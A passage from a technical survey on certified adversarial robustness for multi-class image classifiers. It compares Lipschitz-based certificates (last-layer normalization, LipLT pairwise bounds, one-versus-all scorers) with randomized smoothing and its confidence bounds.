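| 15 | +4.80 | +4.71 | +0.16 | +0.58 |
| 20 | +3.80 | +4.14 | −0.34 | −0.43 |
| 25 | +2.95 | +4.28 | +1.30 | +1.04 |
| 30 | +3.31 | +4.08 | −0.25 | −0.09 |
| 35 | +2.80 | +3.76 | +0.59 | +0.55 |
| 40 | +1.10 | +1.71 | +2.40 | +3.88 |

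The best-known result is for LipConvnet-15 on CIFAR-100, where clean accuracy rose from 42.92% to 47.72% and certified accuracy from 28.81% to 33.52%. This was the largest gain among the eight depths, but seven of the eight gained at least 3.7 points of certified accuracy. At the larger radius of 108/255, the certified accuracy of LipConvnet-15 rose from 10.73% to 13.76%.

On CIFAR-10, Singla and colleagues saw no significant gain and left LLN out of their main results. Most of the changes are a few tenths of a point in either direction and may be noise, since they report only one figure per configuration. The exception is the 40-layer network, which gained more on CIFAR-10 than on CIFAR-100, so the number of classes alone does not explain its gain. Very deep LipConvnets were generally harder to train, and on CIFAR-100 the 40-layer network gained another 3.08 points of certified accuracy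 when a different activation replaced MaxMin.

Most of the improvement came from the trained network rather than the new formula. The two certificates are identical when the rows are orthogonal, so applying the pairwise formula to the old networks would have changed nothing. Clean accuracy, which does not involve a certificate, rose by about as much as certified accuracy. Among the images that LipConvnet-15 classified correctly, the certified share rose only from 67% to 70%. If it had stayed at 67%, the higher clean accuracy would still have added 3.2 of the 4.7 points.

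The extra room between the rows cannot explain the results either. The simplex limit lets rows spread further past perpendicular with ten classes than with 100, so if room were the reason, CIFAR-10 should have gained more than CIFAR-100. The results fit the argument about constrained learning better, but they do not show whether the other rows lose information when one row turns. They also cover only SOC convolutions, because Singla and colleagues report BCOP and Cayley networks on CIFAR-100 only with LLN.

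The procedure adds almost no computation. Classifying 10,000 CIFAR-100 test images with LipConvnet-15 took 7.31 seconds without LLN and 7.26 seconds with it. The certificate assumes that h has Lipschitz constant 1, which SOC achieves only approximately. Singla and colleagues bound the constant of their deepest network by 1.0001, and correcting for the measured deviation lowered a few reported accuracies by 0.01 points.

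LLN is still in use, although LipConvnet is no longer a leading design. In *LIPSHIFT*, Menon, Franco and Günnemann (2025) use it as the last layer of LipShiFT, a vision transformer that shifts some of its channels sideways instead of computing attention. They chose it because it helps when there are many classes, and they note that it had also improved LiResNet, a residual network. On CIFAR-100, LipShiFT reached 34.1% certified accuracy at 36/255, close to the 33.5% of LipConvnet-15 with LLN. LipShiFT and LiResNet both have 49 million parameters, but with extra generated training images LipShiFT reached 35.8% and LiResNet 41.5%, so a good last layer evidently does not make up for differences in the shared network.

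LipShiFT also shows how the certificate depends on the constant of h. Menon and colleagues train with dropout, which randomly switches units off, and at inference they multiply the network's Lipschitz bound by one minus the dropout rate. This is valid only if the deployed network multiplies its signals by that factor. Otherwise, the denominators are too small and the certified radii too large.

### Bounding a pair through the whole network

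If the shared network h is not 1-Lipschitz by construction, the row distance is multiplied by a bound on h's Lipschitz constant. This bound is usually the product of the layer constants, which can be very loose. The multiplication also assumes that the features move along w_i − w_j as fast as they can move in any direction.

Fazlyab and colleagues instead treat each score difference as a network of its own, made of the shared layers followed by the single row u = w_i − w_j. They bound its constant with a method called LipLT. For ReLU, the method starts from the identity

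max(0, z) = z/2 + |z|/2.

The first part is linear, and the second has Lipschitz constant ½ instead of 1. For a network with one hidden layer and weight matrix V, this gives

L_ij ≤ ½ · ‖uᵀV‖ + ½ · ‖u‖ · ‖V‖.

The layer product is ‖u‖ · ‖V‖. LipLT replaces half of this product with ½‖uᵀV‖, which is smaller unless u is parallel to the output direction in which V stretches inputs most.

Deeper networks need one such step per layer. Let V_0, V_1, … be the weight matrices and m_k a bound on the constant of the map from the input to the values entering the ReLU after V_k. Then m_0 = ‖V_0‖, and for a plain ReLU network the recursion is

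m_k = 2^(−k) · ‖V_k ⋯ V_0‖ + Σ 2^(−(k−j)) · ‖V_k ⋯ V_(j+1)‖ · m_j,

where j runs from 0 to k − 1. In the final step, the row u takes the place of V_k. The powers of two add up to 1, and each term they multiply is at most the product of the layer norms, so the result can never exceed that product. Fazlyab and colleagues prove this for residual networks as well.

In the earlier example of two layers that undo each other, with a ReLU in between, the two scores are max(0, x_1) and max(0, x_2), so the true pairwise constant is √2, or about 1.41. The rows of the second layer are (½, 0) and (0, 2), so u = (½, −2).

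| Method | √2 times the joint bound | Pair bounded directly |
|---|---|---|
| Layer product | 5.66 | 4.12 |
| LipLT | 3.54 | 2.77 |

Both changes help, but the best bound is still almost twice the true constant. LipSDP, the semidefinite method, gives the exact value here. Fazlyab and colleagues accept the looser bound because LipLT works on much larger networks and is fast enough to use in training.

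They also compared the bounds on three networks they had trained with LipLT in the loss. The third data set, Tiny ImageNet, has 200 classes. The table gives averages over all pairs of classes.

| Data set | L_ij, LipLT | L_i + L_j, LipLT | √2 L, LipLT | L_ij, layer product | √2 L, layer product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 64.1 | 212.7 | 419.8 | 266.1 | 2,759.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 11.3 | 18.3 | 23.4 | 93.5 | 139.8 |
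| Tiny ImageNet | 9.5 | 14.8 | 60.4 | 313.6 | 2,057.0 |

With LipLT, bounding each pair directly gave constants 2.1 to 6.5 times smaller than √2 L, and 1.6 to 3.3 times smaller than the sum of two per-class constants. The ratio to √2 L was about the same for MNIST and Tiny ImageNet, so it does not depend on the number of classes alone. Pairwise constants computed with LipLT were 4 to 33 times smaller than those computed with the layer product. The networks had been trained specifically to reduce the pairwise LipLT bounds, so the ratios could well be smaller for other networks.

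On MNIST at a radius of 1.58, the layer product certified barely 1% of the test images, too few to be useful, while Fazlyab and colleagues report 63.37% certified accuracy with LipLT. Their CIFAR-10 network reached 64.16% at a radius of 36/255. On Tiny ImageNet, which has the most classes of the three datasets, tighter constants did not lead to a better classifier. Their network reached only 17.98%, compared with 23.4% for the best earlier method in their comparison.

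LipLT also does not improve on LLN when the shared layers are square orthogonal matrices. Multiplying u by such matrices does not change its length, so the recursion reduces to ‖w_i − w_j‖, the constant that LLN uses.

### The cost of many pairs

K classes form K(K − 1)/2 pairs, which is 4,950 for 100 classes, 19,900 for 200 and 499,500 for 1,000. With LLN, the constants for all these pairs take little computation, because each one is the distance between two short vectors. For 1,000 classes and 512 features, computing all the distances takes about 256 million multiplications, and this has to be done only once for a finished network.

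LipLT takes more computation because the number of matrix norms it needs grows with the square of the depth. Fazlyab and colleagues compute these norms in parallel, so the running time grows only in proportion to the depth. Training changes the weights at every step, so it also has to recompute the pairwise constants each time and differentiate through them. Fazlyab and colleagues say this may become too slow for very deep networks or large numbers of classes.

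We can share much of this work across pairs, because the bounds m_k for the hidden layers are the same for every pair and only the terms containing u differ. Each of these terms is the length of the vector we get by multiplying u by a product of weight matrices. Since u = w_i − w_j, we can multiply each of the K rows by the matrices once and then take distances between the results, as in LLN. This requires K passes through the linear layers instead of K(K − 1)/2. The saving follows from the formula and is not a measured result.

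At test time the weights are fixed, and certifying an input with predicted class y requires only the K − 1 constants that involve y. For 1,000 classes, that means 999 divisions per image. With LLN, most of these divisions are unnecessary. No two rows are more than 2 apart, so a class whose score is g below the top score gives a radius of at least g/2. If the runner-up gives a radius of 0.3, we can ignore every class that trails the top score by 0.6 or more.

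## A separate scorer for each class

Last Layer Normalization gives each class its own row in the last layer, but all the rows use the same features. One-versus-all goes further and trains a separate network for each class to classify whether an input belongs to that class. This splits a K-class problem into K two-class problems. The network for class i outputs one score f_i(x), which is positive when the network classifies the input as class i and negative when it does not. The classifier predicts the class with the highest score.

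### From K networks to one

The table lists three designs, ranging from fully separate scorers to a single bound on all the scorers. In each row, the shared layers or separate networks are 1-Lipschitz.

| Design | Guaranteed constant | Certified radius | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| K separate networks | 1 for each score | Half the margin | K networks to train and run |
| Shared layers, each row of the last layer scaled to length 1 | 1 for each score, and the row distance for each pair | Smallest gap divided by row distance, which is at least half the margin | One network and K row lengths |
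| Shared layers, last layer with spectral norm at most 1 | 1 for the whole score vector | Margin divided by √2, or more with row distances | One network, plus a constraint on the whole last layer |

The radius from K separate networks does not depend on K, but the total number of parameters grows with K. DEEL, a French and Canadian research programme, publishes DEEL-TORCHLIP, a PyTorch library of 1-Lipschitz layers. Its *Example 4* trains a small network on Fashion-MNIST, a set of grey-scale images of clothing in ten classes. Judging by its layer sizes, the network has about 106,000 parameters, only 650 of them in the last layer. Ten separate networks of this kind would have over a million parameters, and 1,000 would have 105 million. A shared network with 1,000 outputs would need only about 170,000.

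Separate training also gives each network an imbalanced task. With 1,000 equally common classes, a network that always answers no is right on 99.9% of the examples.

DEEL's *Demo 4* for the TensorFlow library explains that a true one-versus-all classifier would need ten networks, and instead uses one shared body with ten outputs. It reports that experiments showed no loss of performance, but gives no numbers. Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021) made the same choice in *Pay attention to your loss* after early experiments in which sharing did no harm, but they didn't publish the numbers either.

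The closest measurement is Singla and colleagues' comparison of an orthogonal last layer with one whose rows are normalized separately. Both designs had shared layers, so the result does not show what separate networks would achieve. A fair test would give the separate networks the same total size as the shared one. With 106,000 parameters and ten classes, each separate network would have about 10,600. If every class got a full-size network instead, the test could not distinguish the effect of separation from that of size.

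### How the DEEL libraries normalize the outputs

In both libraries, the disjoint_neurons setting determines which guarantee holds. When it is on, the last layer scales each output's weights to length 1 but, as DEEL notes in its reference manual, does not make the outputs orthogonal to each other. Last Layer Normalization uses the same normalization. The setting is on by default in DEEL's PyTorch layer.

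DEEL warns that a network with this last layer is not 1-Lipschitz as a whole, even though each output is. Both worked examples therefore certify a radius of half the margin. They could certify a larger radius with almost no extra computation by using the row distances instead.

When the setting is off, the layer scales the whole weight matrix to a Frobenius norm of 1. The spectral norm is then at most 1, so the joint certificate applies and the divisor is √2. But this scaling shrinks the scores. If the K rows have equal lengths, each has length 1/√K, so the margin is √K times smaller than with unit-length rows in the same directions. The radius is then the unit-row margin divided by √(2K), which is the weak certificate that the stacking rule gives.

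The divisor therefore has to change with the setting. The PyTorch example mixes up the two divisors. It correctly divides by 2 when it prints its certificates, but the function that draws the images divides by √2, so the radii shown next to the images are 41% larger. Those larger radii are guaranteed only if the predicted class's row is at most √2 away from the row of every other class, which the layer does not enforce.

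The attacks in the example did not reveal the error because even the inflated radii were smaller than the successful perturbations. For ten test images, one from each class, the smallest successful perturbation DEEL found was between 1.6 and 6.5 times the half-margin radius. A stronger attack might find smaller perturbations.

### Highest score or positive score

Béthune and colleagues conclude that one-versus-all gives no meaningful certificates. A two-class scorer changes its answer where its score is zero, and x is certified to be at least |f_i(x)| away from any such point. With K classes, the prediction depends on which score is highest, so a scorer's zero level is generally not the decision boundary.

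The premise is correct, but the conclusion does not follow. Suppose three 1-Lipschitz scorers give an input the scores 0.9, −0.1 and −0.8. We can certify three different statements about this input:

| Statement | Holds for perturbations smaller than |
|---|---|
| The scorer for class 1 still answers yes | 0.9 |
| Class 1 still has the highest score | (0.9 + 0.1)/2 = 0.5 |
| No scorer changes its answer | 0.1 |

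The radius of 0.1 comes from looking only at the signs of the scores. As long as class 1 is the only one with a positive score, it also has the highest score, so 0.1 is a valid radius for the prediction, but it is smaller than necessary. After a perturbation of 0.2, the score for class 2 might be positive, at 0.1, but class 1 would still have a score of at least 0.7.

Half the margin is never smaller than the sign-based radius. Let the top score be a > 0 and the highest rival score be −b < 0. The sign-based radius is the smaller of a and b, while half the margin is their average, (a + b)/2. The two radii are equal only if a = b.

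The same holds when the scorers have different constants. Against a rival j with score −b_j, the per-class certificate gives a radius of (a + b_j)/(L_y + L_j). This is a weighted average of a/L_y and b_j/L_j, the distances at which the two scores could first reach zero, so it is at least the smaller of the two.

Half the margin is also a valid certified radius when the signs of the scores do not identify one class. With the scores 0.9, 0.4 and −0.8, two scores are positive, but class 1 still has a certified radius of 0.25. With −0.1, −0.5 and −0.9, all the scores are negative, and the radius is 0.2. The sign-based radius is the right one only if the signs themselves matter, for example because an image can belong to several classes or because the system rejects inputs whose scores are all negative.

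Béthune and colleagues derive the half-margin bound themselves, right after rejecting one-versus-all, and it requires only that each score be 1-Lipschitz. Their objection applies better to training. A two-class loss moves each score away from zero, whereas the certificate depends on the gap between scores. In the example, such a loss would push the score of −0.1 further from zero even though it is already one unit below the top score. They report that a multi-class loss based on the gaps gave higher robust accuracy and trained faster than one-versus-all, but they give no figures.

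Separately trained scorers also need a common scale, because multiplying only one of the scores by a constant can change the predicted class. If one network uses only half of its permitted slope, its scores may be too close to zero to exceed the others. The certificates remain valid, but the classifier may make more mistakes.

### Scores that make the certificate exact

Depending on the functions that the scorers compute, the per-class certificate can be exact despite its factor of 2. For any decision boundary, there are scores for which half the margin is the exact distance to the boundary.

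Béthune and colleagues construct a different set of scores, which favours the pairwise certificate. The predicted class gets the score d(x), the distance from x to the boundary, and all the others get 0, as in the exact pairwise certificate from *Limitations of Piecewise Linearity*. They also allow gaps between the class regions, and place the boundary where the two nearest regions are equally far away.

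Every pairwise constant is again at most 1, because the straight line between two inputs of different classes crosses the boundary. The joint constant is 1 by the same argument. The margin is d(x), so the pairwise certificate is exact, while the joint certificate gives d(x)/√2 and the per-class certificate gives d(x)/2.

Separate scorers can instead compute one signed distance per class. Suppose the class regions fill the input space, and let g_i(x) be the distance from x to the edge of region i, positive inside the region and negative outside it. Each g_i is 1-Lipschitz. If x is in region y at distance d from the boundary, then g_y(x) = d. The class on the other side of the nearest boundary point scores −d, and no rival scores higher. The margin is 2d, so half the margin is exactly d. The sign-based radius is also d, because the zero levels of these ideal scorers coincide with the decision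 boundary.

A line with three classes shows the difference between the two constructions. Class 1 covers the numbers below 0, class 2 those from 0 to 2, and class 3 those above 2. The input x = 0.5 is in class 2, at a distance of 0.5 from the boundary with class 1.

| Scores at x = 0.5 | Pairwise radius | Joint radius | Per-class radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the predicted class is nonzero: 0, 0.5, 0 | 0.5 | 0.354 | 0.25 |
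| Signed distance for each class: −0.5, 0.5, −1.5 | 0.5 | 0.408 | 0.5 |

In the second row, every score has slope 1 or −1, so the joint constant is √3. For K classes arranged in strips like these, the joint constant is √K. The joint radius for the same input therefore shrinks as K grows, while the per-class radius remains exact.

Shared layers with unit-length rows cannot compute the three signed distances in this example. Between 0 and 1, the scores of classes 2 and 3 both rise at the maximum rate of 1. If the features are 1-Lipschitz, the rows w_2 and w_3 must then both point in the direction in which the features move, so w_2 = w_3. The two scores would therefore differ by a constant, but above 1 the score of class 2 falls while that of class 3 keeps rising.

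A shared network can still certify 0.5 at this input if it uses other scores and the row distances. For example, suppose the three rows lie in a plane at angles of 120°. The features move in the direction of w_2 − w_1 until x = 1 and in the direction of w_3 − w_2 after that, with offsets chosen so that the scores tie at x = 0 and x = 2. At x = 0.5, the gap between classes 2 and 1 is 0.866 and the row distance is √3, so the radius is 0.866/√3 = 0.5. Dividing the gap by 2, as the DEEL examples do, gives 0.433. Unlike the separate scorers, the shared network needs pairwise constants for an exact certificate. All of these comparisons are direct calculations from the definitions.

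### From ideal scores to trained networks

*Limitations of Piecewise Linearity for Efficient Robustness Certification* states a general version of this result as a completeness theorem. A certification method is complete for a family of functions if, for every decision boundary the family can produce, some function in the family has that boundary and allows the method to certify every input that is robust at radius ε. Lipschitz certification is complete for the family of all Lipschitz functions.

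The definition lets the learner choose the scores. If the scores were fixed, completeness would amount to exact verification, which is impractical for large networks.

Completeness fails for piecewise-linear networks, which include all networks built from linear layers and ReLU, MaxMin or GroupSort, because their level curves cannot be truly round near the corners of the boundary. The failure can become much worse in high dimensions. Suppose n flat pieces of boundary meet at right angles, and the level surfaces run parallel to them. On the outer side of the corner, the certificate misses a whole cube with sides of length ε. Only the points of the cube within ε of the corner are truly not robust, and their share of the volume is

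π^(n/2) / (2^n · Γ(n/2 + 1)),

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. The share is 79% in two dimensions, 52% in three and 0.25% in ten. In ten dimensions, more than 99% of the points in the cube are therefore robust but uncertified, and some of them are more than 3ε from the boundary.

More units let a network approximate a rounded level surface, but training rewards this only near training examples. A test image near a corner away from those examples may remain uncertified even though its prediction is correct and stable. *Limitations of Piecewise Linearity* therefore recommends developing smooth activations that also preserve the gradient's length.

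Separate scorers have another advantage in theory, because each has a single output and the existing approximation theorems cover only single-output functions. The case of vector outputs remains open.

Suppose the inputs come from a bounded region, and K separate 1-Lipschitz networks approximate the signed distances g_i with errors of at most η. The margin is off by at most 2η, so half the margin is at least d − η. Separate networks can therefore certify radii as close as we like to the true distances, for any number of classes. We can place the K networks side by side and treat them as one, so the vector case is not an obstacle to per-class certificates. The open question matters for a network with a bound on the Euclidean length of the whole score vector.

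As Béthune and colleagues describe it, the theorem of Anil and colleagues requires each row of the first weight matrix to have Euclidean length at most 1, and the absolute values in each row of every later matrix to add up to at most 1. Most networks in practice use orthogonal matrices, which the theorem does not cover. Béthune and colleagues add that neither they nor Anil and colleagues had encountered a function that the orthogonal networks could not approximate.

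They also tested how much a jointly bounded network can fit. They gave the CIFAR-100 training images random labels and trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units, whose Lipschitz bound was 1.002. It reached 99.96% accuracy on those images and 1% on new images, as expected for random labels with 100 classes. At least for these images, neither the Lipschitz bound nor the number of classes prevented the network from representing a complicated decision boundary. The approximation theorems do not specify how large a network has to be, and neither the theorems nor this experiment shows that training on real labels will find a boundary that generalizes.

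### Guarantees for one class

Some applications need a guarantee for only one class. A spammer wants a filter to accept spam as ordinary mail, but has no reason to make ordinary mail look like spam, so a single 1-Lipschitz scorer for spam is enough. If a message scores 0.9, no perturbation smaller than 0.9 can change its classification from spam to not spam.

Pfrommer, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Asymmetric Certified Robustness via Feature-Convex Neural Networks*, use the one-sided nature of the problem to avoid a global bound on most of the network. Their classifier computes g(φ(x)), where φ is a simple feature map with a known Lipschitz constant and g is a convex function. A positive value means the sensitive class, such as spam. For an input in that class, the certified radius in the ℓp norm is

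r = g(φ(x)) / (L_φ · ‖∇g(φ(x))‖_q),

where L_φ is the Lipschitz constant of φ in the ℓp norm and 1/p + 1/q = 1.

The proof relies on a convex function never being below its tangent plane. If the input moves by δ, the features move by at most L_φ‖δ‖, so the tangent plane at φ(x) falls by at most ‖∇g(φ(x))‖_q · L_φ‖δ‖. If this drop is less than g(φ(x)), the plane stays positive, and so does g. The radius requires the slope of g only at φ(x). One trained network gives certificates in every ℓp norm.

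For example, let g(x) = x² − 1 on the real line, with φ(x) = x. This function has no global Lipschitz constant, so the ordinary certificate gives no radius. At x = 3, its value is 8 and its slope is 6, which gives a radius of 8/6 ≈ 1.33, while the true distance to the boundary at x = 1 is 2. At x = 0, the value is −1 and the input belongs to the other class. The tangent plane gives no guarantee there because it bounds a convex function only from below, and certifying a negative value requires an upper bound.

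To make g convex, Pfrommer and colleagues use ReLU and allow only non-negative weights between hidden layers. The inputs where a convex g is zero or negative form a convex set, which would severely restrict the non-sensitive class if g acted directly on the image. They loosen this restriction by applying g to the features φ(x) = (x − μ, |x − μ|), where μ is the average of the data for each colour channel. The Lipschitz constant of φ in the Euclidean norm is at most √2, because each pixel affects two features.

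A threshold added to the score controls the balance between the classes. Raising it enlarges the radii for the sensitive class, but the classifier then accepts fewer inputs as ordinary. In the limit, every radius is infinite and the accuracy on the other class is zero. To compare their method with others, Pfrommer and colleagues choose the threshold that gives both classes the same clean accuracy. They tested the method on malware and on pairs of classes from three image data sets, such as cats and dogs from CIFAR-10. They report radii competitive with those of the best existing methods, with much less computation.

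They suggest one-versus-all as a way to handle more classes, but convexity does not certify which class will have the highest score. It gives a lower bound on the top score but does not limit how fast a rival's score can rise, so the rival could overtake it. The guarantee covers only a positive result from an individual scorer. If the classifier instead checks the classes in a fixed order and stops at the first positive result, the guarantee applies in full to the first class checked.

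One-class scorers take the separation further, since each learns to distinguish a single class from everything else, without a fixed list of other classes. Brau and colleagues cite a 2023 design for such a scorer that trains a 1-Lipschitz network as a signed distance function. Its score is a certified distance to the edge of the class, like the ideal scores g_i. In principle, K such networks could form a K-class classifier with half the margin as its certificate. Adding a class would then require only one new network and would not change the bounds on the others.

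## Randomized smoothing as a per-class bound

If every class score is 1-Lipschitz, half the margin is a valid radius, however the scores were produced. Randomized smoothing produces 1-Lipschitz scores from a base classifier whose own Lipschitz constant may be unknown or infinite. It makes noisy copies of the input x by adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, and the smoothed classifier returns the class that the base classifier predicts most often over these copies.

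Let p_i be the probability that the base classifier outputs class i on a noisy copy of x. p_i changes gradually with x, even where the base classifier's output jumps at a decision boundary, because a small change in x shifts the distribution of noisy copies only slightly.

### The Lipschitz constant of a smoothed score

Let Φ(z) be the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and let Φ⁻¹ be its inverse. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.8) ≈ 0.84. Φ⁻¹(p) grows without limit as p approaches 1. The smoothed score of class i is G_i(x) = Φ⁻¹(p_i). Salman and colleagues proved in 2019 that G_i has Lipschitz constant at most 1/σ for any base classifier. Brau and colleagues use this result to connect smoothing with Lipschitz networks.

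To see why, take σ = 1 and move x in some direction u. Let s be the component of the noise along u, and let F_i be 1 when the base classifier answers i and 0 otherwise. By Stein's lemma, p_i changes at a rate equal to the average of s·F_i. The average of F_i is fixed at p_i, so the rate is largest if the base classifier answers i on exactly the share p_i of noisy copies with the highest s. Class i then fills one side of a flat boundary, and the rate is φ(Φ⁻¹(p_i)), where φ is the normal density. The slope of Φ⁻¹ at p_i is 1/φ(Φ⁻¹(p_i)), so G_i changes at a rate of at most 1. For other noise levels, distances scale with σ, so the limit becomes 1/σ.

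Every class has the same constant, so the per-class certificate divides the gap between the top class A and the runner-up B by 1/σ + 1/σ:

r = (G_A − G_B) / (2/σ) = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Cohen and colleagues published this radius in 2019. For σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.8 and p_B = 0.12, it is 0.25 × (0.842 + 1.175) ≈ 0.504. Combining the K scores into a joint constant would give √K/σ and bring back the dependence on K.

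In ordinary networks, row distances gave a tighter bound than the per-class one, but with randomized smoothing, no better pairwise constant can be derived from p_A and p_B alone. Suppose the base classifier answers A on one side of a flat boundary, B beyond a second, parallel boundary, and various other classes in between. Moving from A towards B lowers G_A and raises G_B, both at the maximum rate of 1/σ, so p_A and p_B become equal at exactly the certified distance.

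### Estimating the probabilities

The formula does not contain K, but nobody can compute the p_i exactly for a neural network. Instead, one draws n noisy copies of the input, counts the votes for each class and uses the counts to replace the p_i with confidence bounds. The certificate then fails with probability at most α, which is chosen in advance and is often 0.001.

Cohen and colleagues avoided estimating the other classes' probabilities by substituting the upper bound 1 − p_A for p_B. Since Φ⁻¹(1 − p) = −Φ⁻¹(p), the radius becomes σ·Φ⁻¹(p_A), which needs only a lower bound on p_A, whatever the number of classes. In the example, this substitution reduces the radius from 0.504 to 0.421 even with exact probabilities, because it treats the remaining 20% of votes as if they all went to one class. The formula gives no radius when p_A is 0.5 or less.

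Using the actual runner-up requires an upper bound on its probability, and the sample may rank the rivals incorrectly. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Caillon and colleagues, 2025) therefore starts from the Bonferroni correction, which gives each of the K bounds a failure probability of α/K. The chance that any bound fails is then at most α, even though the vote counts depend on each other.

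The correction moves every bound farther from the observed share. For α = 0.001 and a large sample, a single bound lies about 3.1 standard errors away. With ten classes the distance is 3.7, and with 1,000 it is 4.8. Keeping the same precision with 1,000 bounds therefore takes about 2.4 times as many samples as with one.

The table shows the effect for 1,000 classes, with σ = 0.5, α = 0.001 and 10,000 votes. A separate, smaller sample was used beforehand to select the top class. The figures are illustrative calculations with Clopper–Pearson bounds, which come from the exact distribution of a vote count.

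| Votes for top class / runner-up / all others | Radius if the vote shares were exact | Shortcut | Correction over 1,000 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 / 0 / 0 | unlimited | 1.60 | 1.50 |
| 8,000 / 1,200 / 800 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| 4,500 / 3,000 / 2,500 | 0.10 | none | 0.07 |

The shortcut gives the larger radius when the top class wins almost every vote or one rival gets nearly all the other votes. The correction gives the larger radius when the other votes are spread over several classes, which becomes more common as σ grows. Delattre, Araujo and colleagues (2023), in *The Lipschitz-Variance-Margin Tradeoff for Enhanced Randomized Smoothing*, compared the two radii on photographs from the 1,000-class ImageNet dataset. The radii were equal at σ = 0.25, but the shortcut's radius was 79% of the correction's at σ = 0.4, 46% at σ = 0.5 and zero at σ = 0.6.

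### Grouping the unlikely classes

The 2025 paper reduces the number of bounds with a class partitioning method:

1. Draw a first sample of 100 noisy copies and count the votes.
2. Put the top class and the runner-up in a bucket each, and all the other classes in a third.
3. While the third bucket has more votes than the runner-up, move its most frequent class into a new bucket of its own.
4. Draw a new sample of 10,000 copies and count the votes for each bucket.
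5. Compute a lower bound for the top class and an upper bound for every other bucket, each with failure probability α divided by the number of buckets.
6. Use the largest upper bound as p_B in the radius formula.

The guarantee holds even if the buckets chosen from the first sample group the classes badly, because the bounds come from new samples. An upper bound on a bucket's probability also applies to each class in it, since no class can be more probable than its bucket.

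Delattre and colleagues report that ImageNet usually needs three to five buckets instead of 1,000 bounds. With three buckets, the radii in the table's three rows would be 1.58, 0.48 and 0.08. These are larger than the full correction's radii in every row, and only slightly smaller than the shortcut's when the vote is unanimous. The method helps less when the votes are very scattered. If the first sample gives the runner-up 15 votes and 40 other classes one vote each, step 3 moves 25 of those classes and the total rises to 28 buckets.

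They tested the method on 500 ImageNet images with a ResNet-50 and on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with a ResNet-110, both trained on noisy images. They plot certified accuracy as curves without listing the values. The shortcut did better than the full correction with little noise and worse with more. Partitioning came close to the better of the two with little noise and matched it with more. The gains were slightly larger on ImageNet, as expected with 100 times as many classes.

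A simpler argument removes K from the bounds, provided that a separate sample selects the top class. The lower bound on p_A and each rival's upper bound can each have a failure probability of α/2, without dividing by the number of rivals. This works because the true runner-up is a fixed, though unknown, class. If its upper bound holds, the largest of the rivals' upper bounds is also a valid upper bound on p_B. The certificate can therefore fail only if the bound on p_A or the runner-up's bound fails, which happens with probability at most α. In the table, this gives radii of 1.59, 0.48 and 0.08, at least as large as those from three buckets.

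Delattre and colleagues say that dividing α by two is incorrect and give a numerical counterexample. Their objection applies if the same samples are used to choose the top class and bound its probability, because any of the K lower bounds might then be used. Their partitioning method already separates the two steps, so α/2 would be enough there. This argument follows from the definitions and does not come from their paper.

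### Votes or averaged probabilities

Counting votes discards information, since a noisy copy that the base classifier barely assigns to class A counts as much as one it assigns there with high confidence. The 2023 paper instead averages other functions, which map the K scores to a point on the probability simplex, the set of lists of K non-negative numbers that add up to 1. Voting is one such map, giving 1 to the highest score and 0 to the rest. Salman's result holds for any output between 0 and 1, so the radius formula stays valid.

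The choice of map involves a trade-off between margin and variance. For the scores (1.2, 0.4, 0), voting gives (1, 0, 0), which has the largest possible margin. Softmax gives about (0.57, 0.26, 0.17), and sparsemax, which picks the point of the simplex nearest to the scores, gives (0.9, 0.1, 0). Near a boundary, however, a little noise can switch a vote between 0 and 1. Softmax and sparsemax are both 1-Lipschitz, so their outputs vary less from one noisy copy to the next.

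Delattre and colleagues link this variation to the Lipschitz constant through the Gaussian Poincaré inequality: the variance of an output with constant L is at most σ²L². To benefit from a low variance, they use a confidence bound called the empirical Bernstein inequality, whose width depends on the variance S of the sample:

√(2S·ln(2/α)/n) + 7·ln(2/α)/(3(n − 1)).

For 10,000 samples and α = 0.001, the width is 0.017 for a class with 80% of the votes (S = 0.16) and would be 0.006 for an averaged output with S = 0.01.

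The best map differs between inputs, so their procedure tries voting, softmax and sparsemax at 50 temperatures, which control how sharply the map favours the highest score. It keeps the combination with the largest radius on a first sample and certifies with a new sample. They applied it, without any retraining, to an existing system by Carlini and colleagues that removes the noise with a diffusion model before classifying. On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy rose from 74.4% to 76.2% at radius 0.25 and from 29.9% to 32.4% at radius 1. On ImageNet, it rose from 51.6% to 53.9% at radius 1 but stayed at 36.0% at radius 1.5.

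### Adding a Lipschitz bound on the base network

The slope of 1/σ allows for a base classifier that jumps from 0 to 1 at a flat boundary. An output with Lipschitz constant L cannot jump, because it needs a distance of at least 1/L to rise from 0 to 1. The steepest case is then a ramp of that width. The 2023 paper shows that the smoothed output, before the Φ⁻¹ transform, has a constant of at most

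L · erf(1 / (2√2 · Lσ)),

where erf(z) = 2Φ(√2·z) − 1. This is smaller than L, the bound from the network alone, and also smaller than 0.40/σ, the bound from smoothing alone. The improvement is greatest when those two are equal. The combined constant is then 21% lower than either, which makes the radius about 26% larger for the same margin.

Delattre and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with a network whose Lipschitz constant was at most 5. All the certificates divided the margin by √2 times a joint constant, and the smoothed versions used 10,000 samples. The researchers let the outputs add up to 3 instead of 1, which changes both the margins and the constants.

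| Bound used | Certified at 0.14 | Certified at 0.25 | Certified at 0.5 | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network's constant, no noise | 40.0% | 27.2% | 9.2% | 0.004 s |
| Smoothing only | 47.9% | 28.2% | 0.0% | 0.9 s |
| Smoothing and network's constant | 52.6% | 39.1% | 13.5% | 0.9 s |

The last two rows report certified results for the same smoothed classifier, so they differ only because of the tighter constant. The first row is for the network without noise, which is a different classifier, and the authors warn against taking its lower figures as proof that random methods are better.

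The 2025 paper applies the ramp argument to the scores G_i. For L = 4 and σ = 0.12, the slope of G_i at p_i = 0.5 is at most 7.0 instead of 1/σ = 8.3. The improvement over 1/σ disappears as p_i approaches 1 or σ becomes large. The paper computes a radius by averaging two distances, Φ⁻¹(p_A)/L_A and −Φ⁻¹(p_B)/L_B, where L_A and L_B are the Lipschitz constants of the two transformed scores near x.

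That average differs from the per-class certificate, which divides the whole gap between the two scores by L_A + L_B. If the scores are 1 and −0.3 and their Lipschitz constants are 1 and 3, the average is 0.55, but the scores could tie at a distance of 0.325. So the average is not a safe radius for arbitrary scores with different constants.

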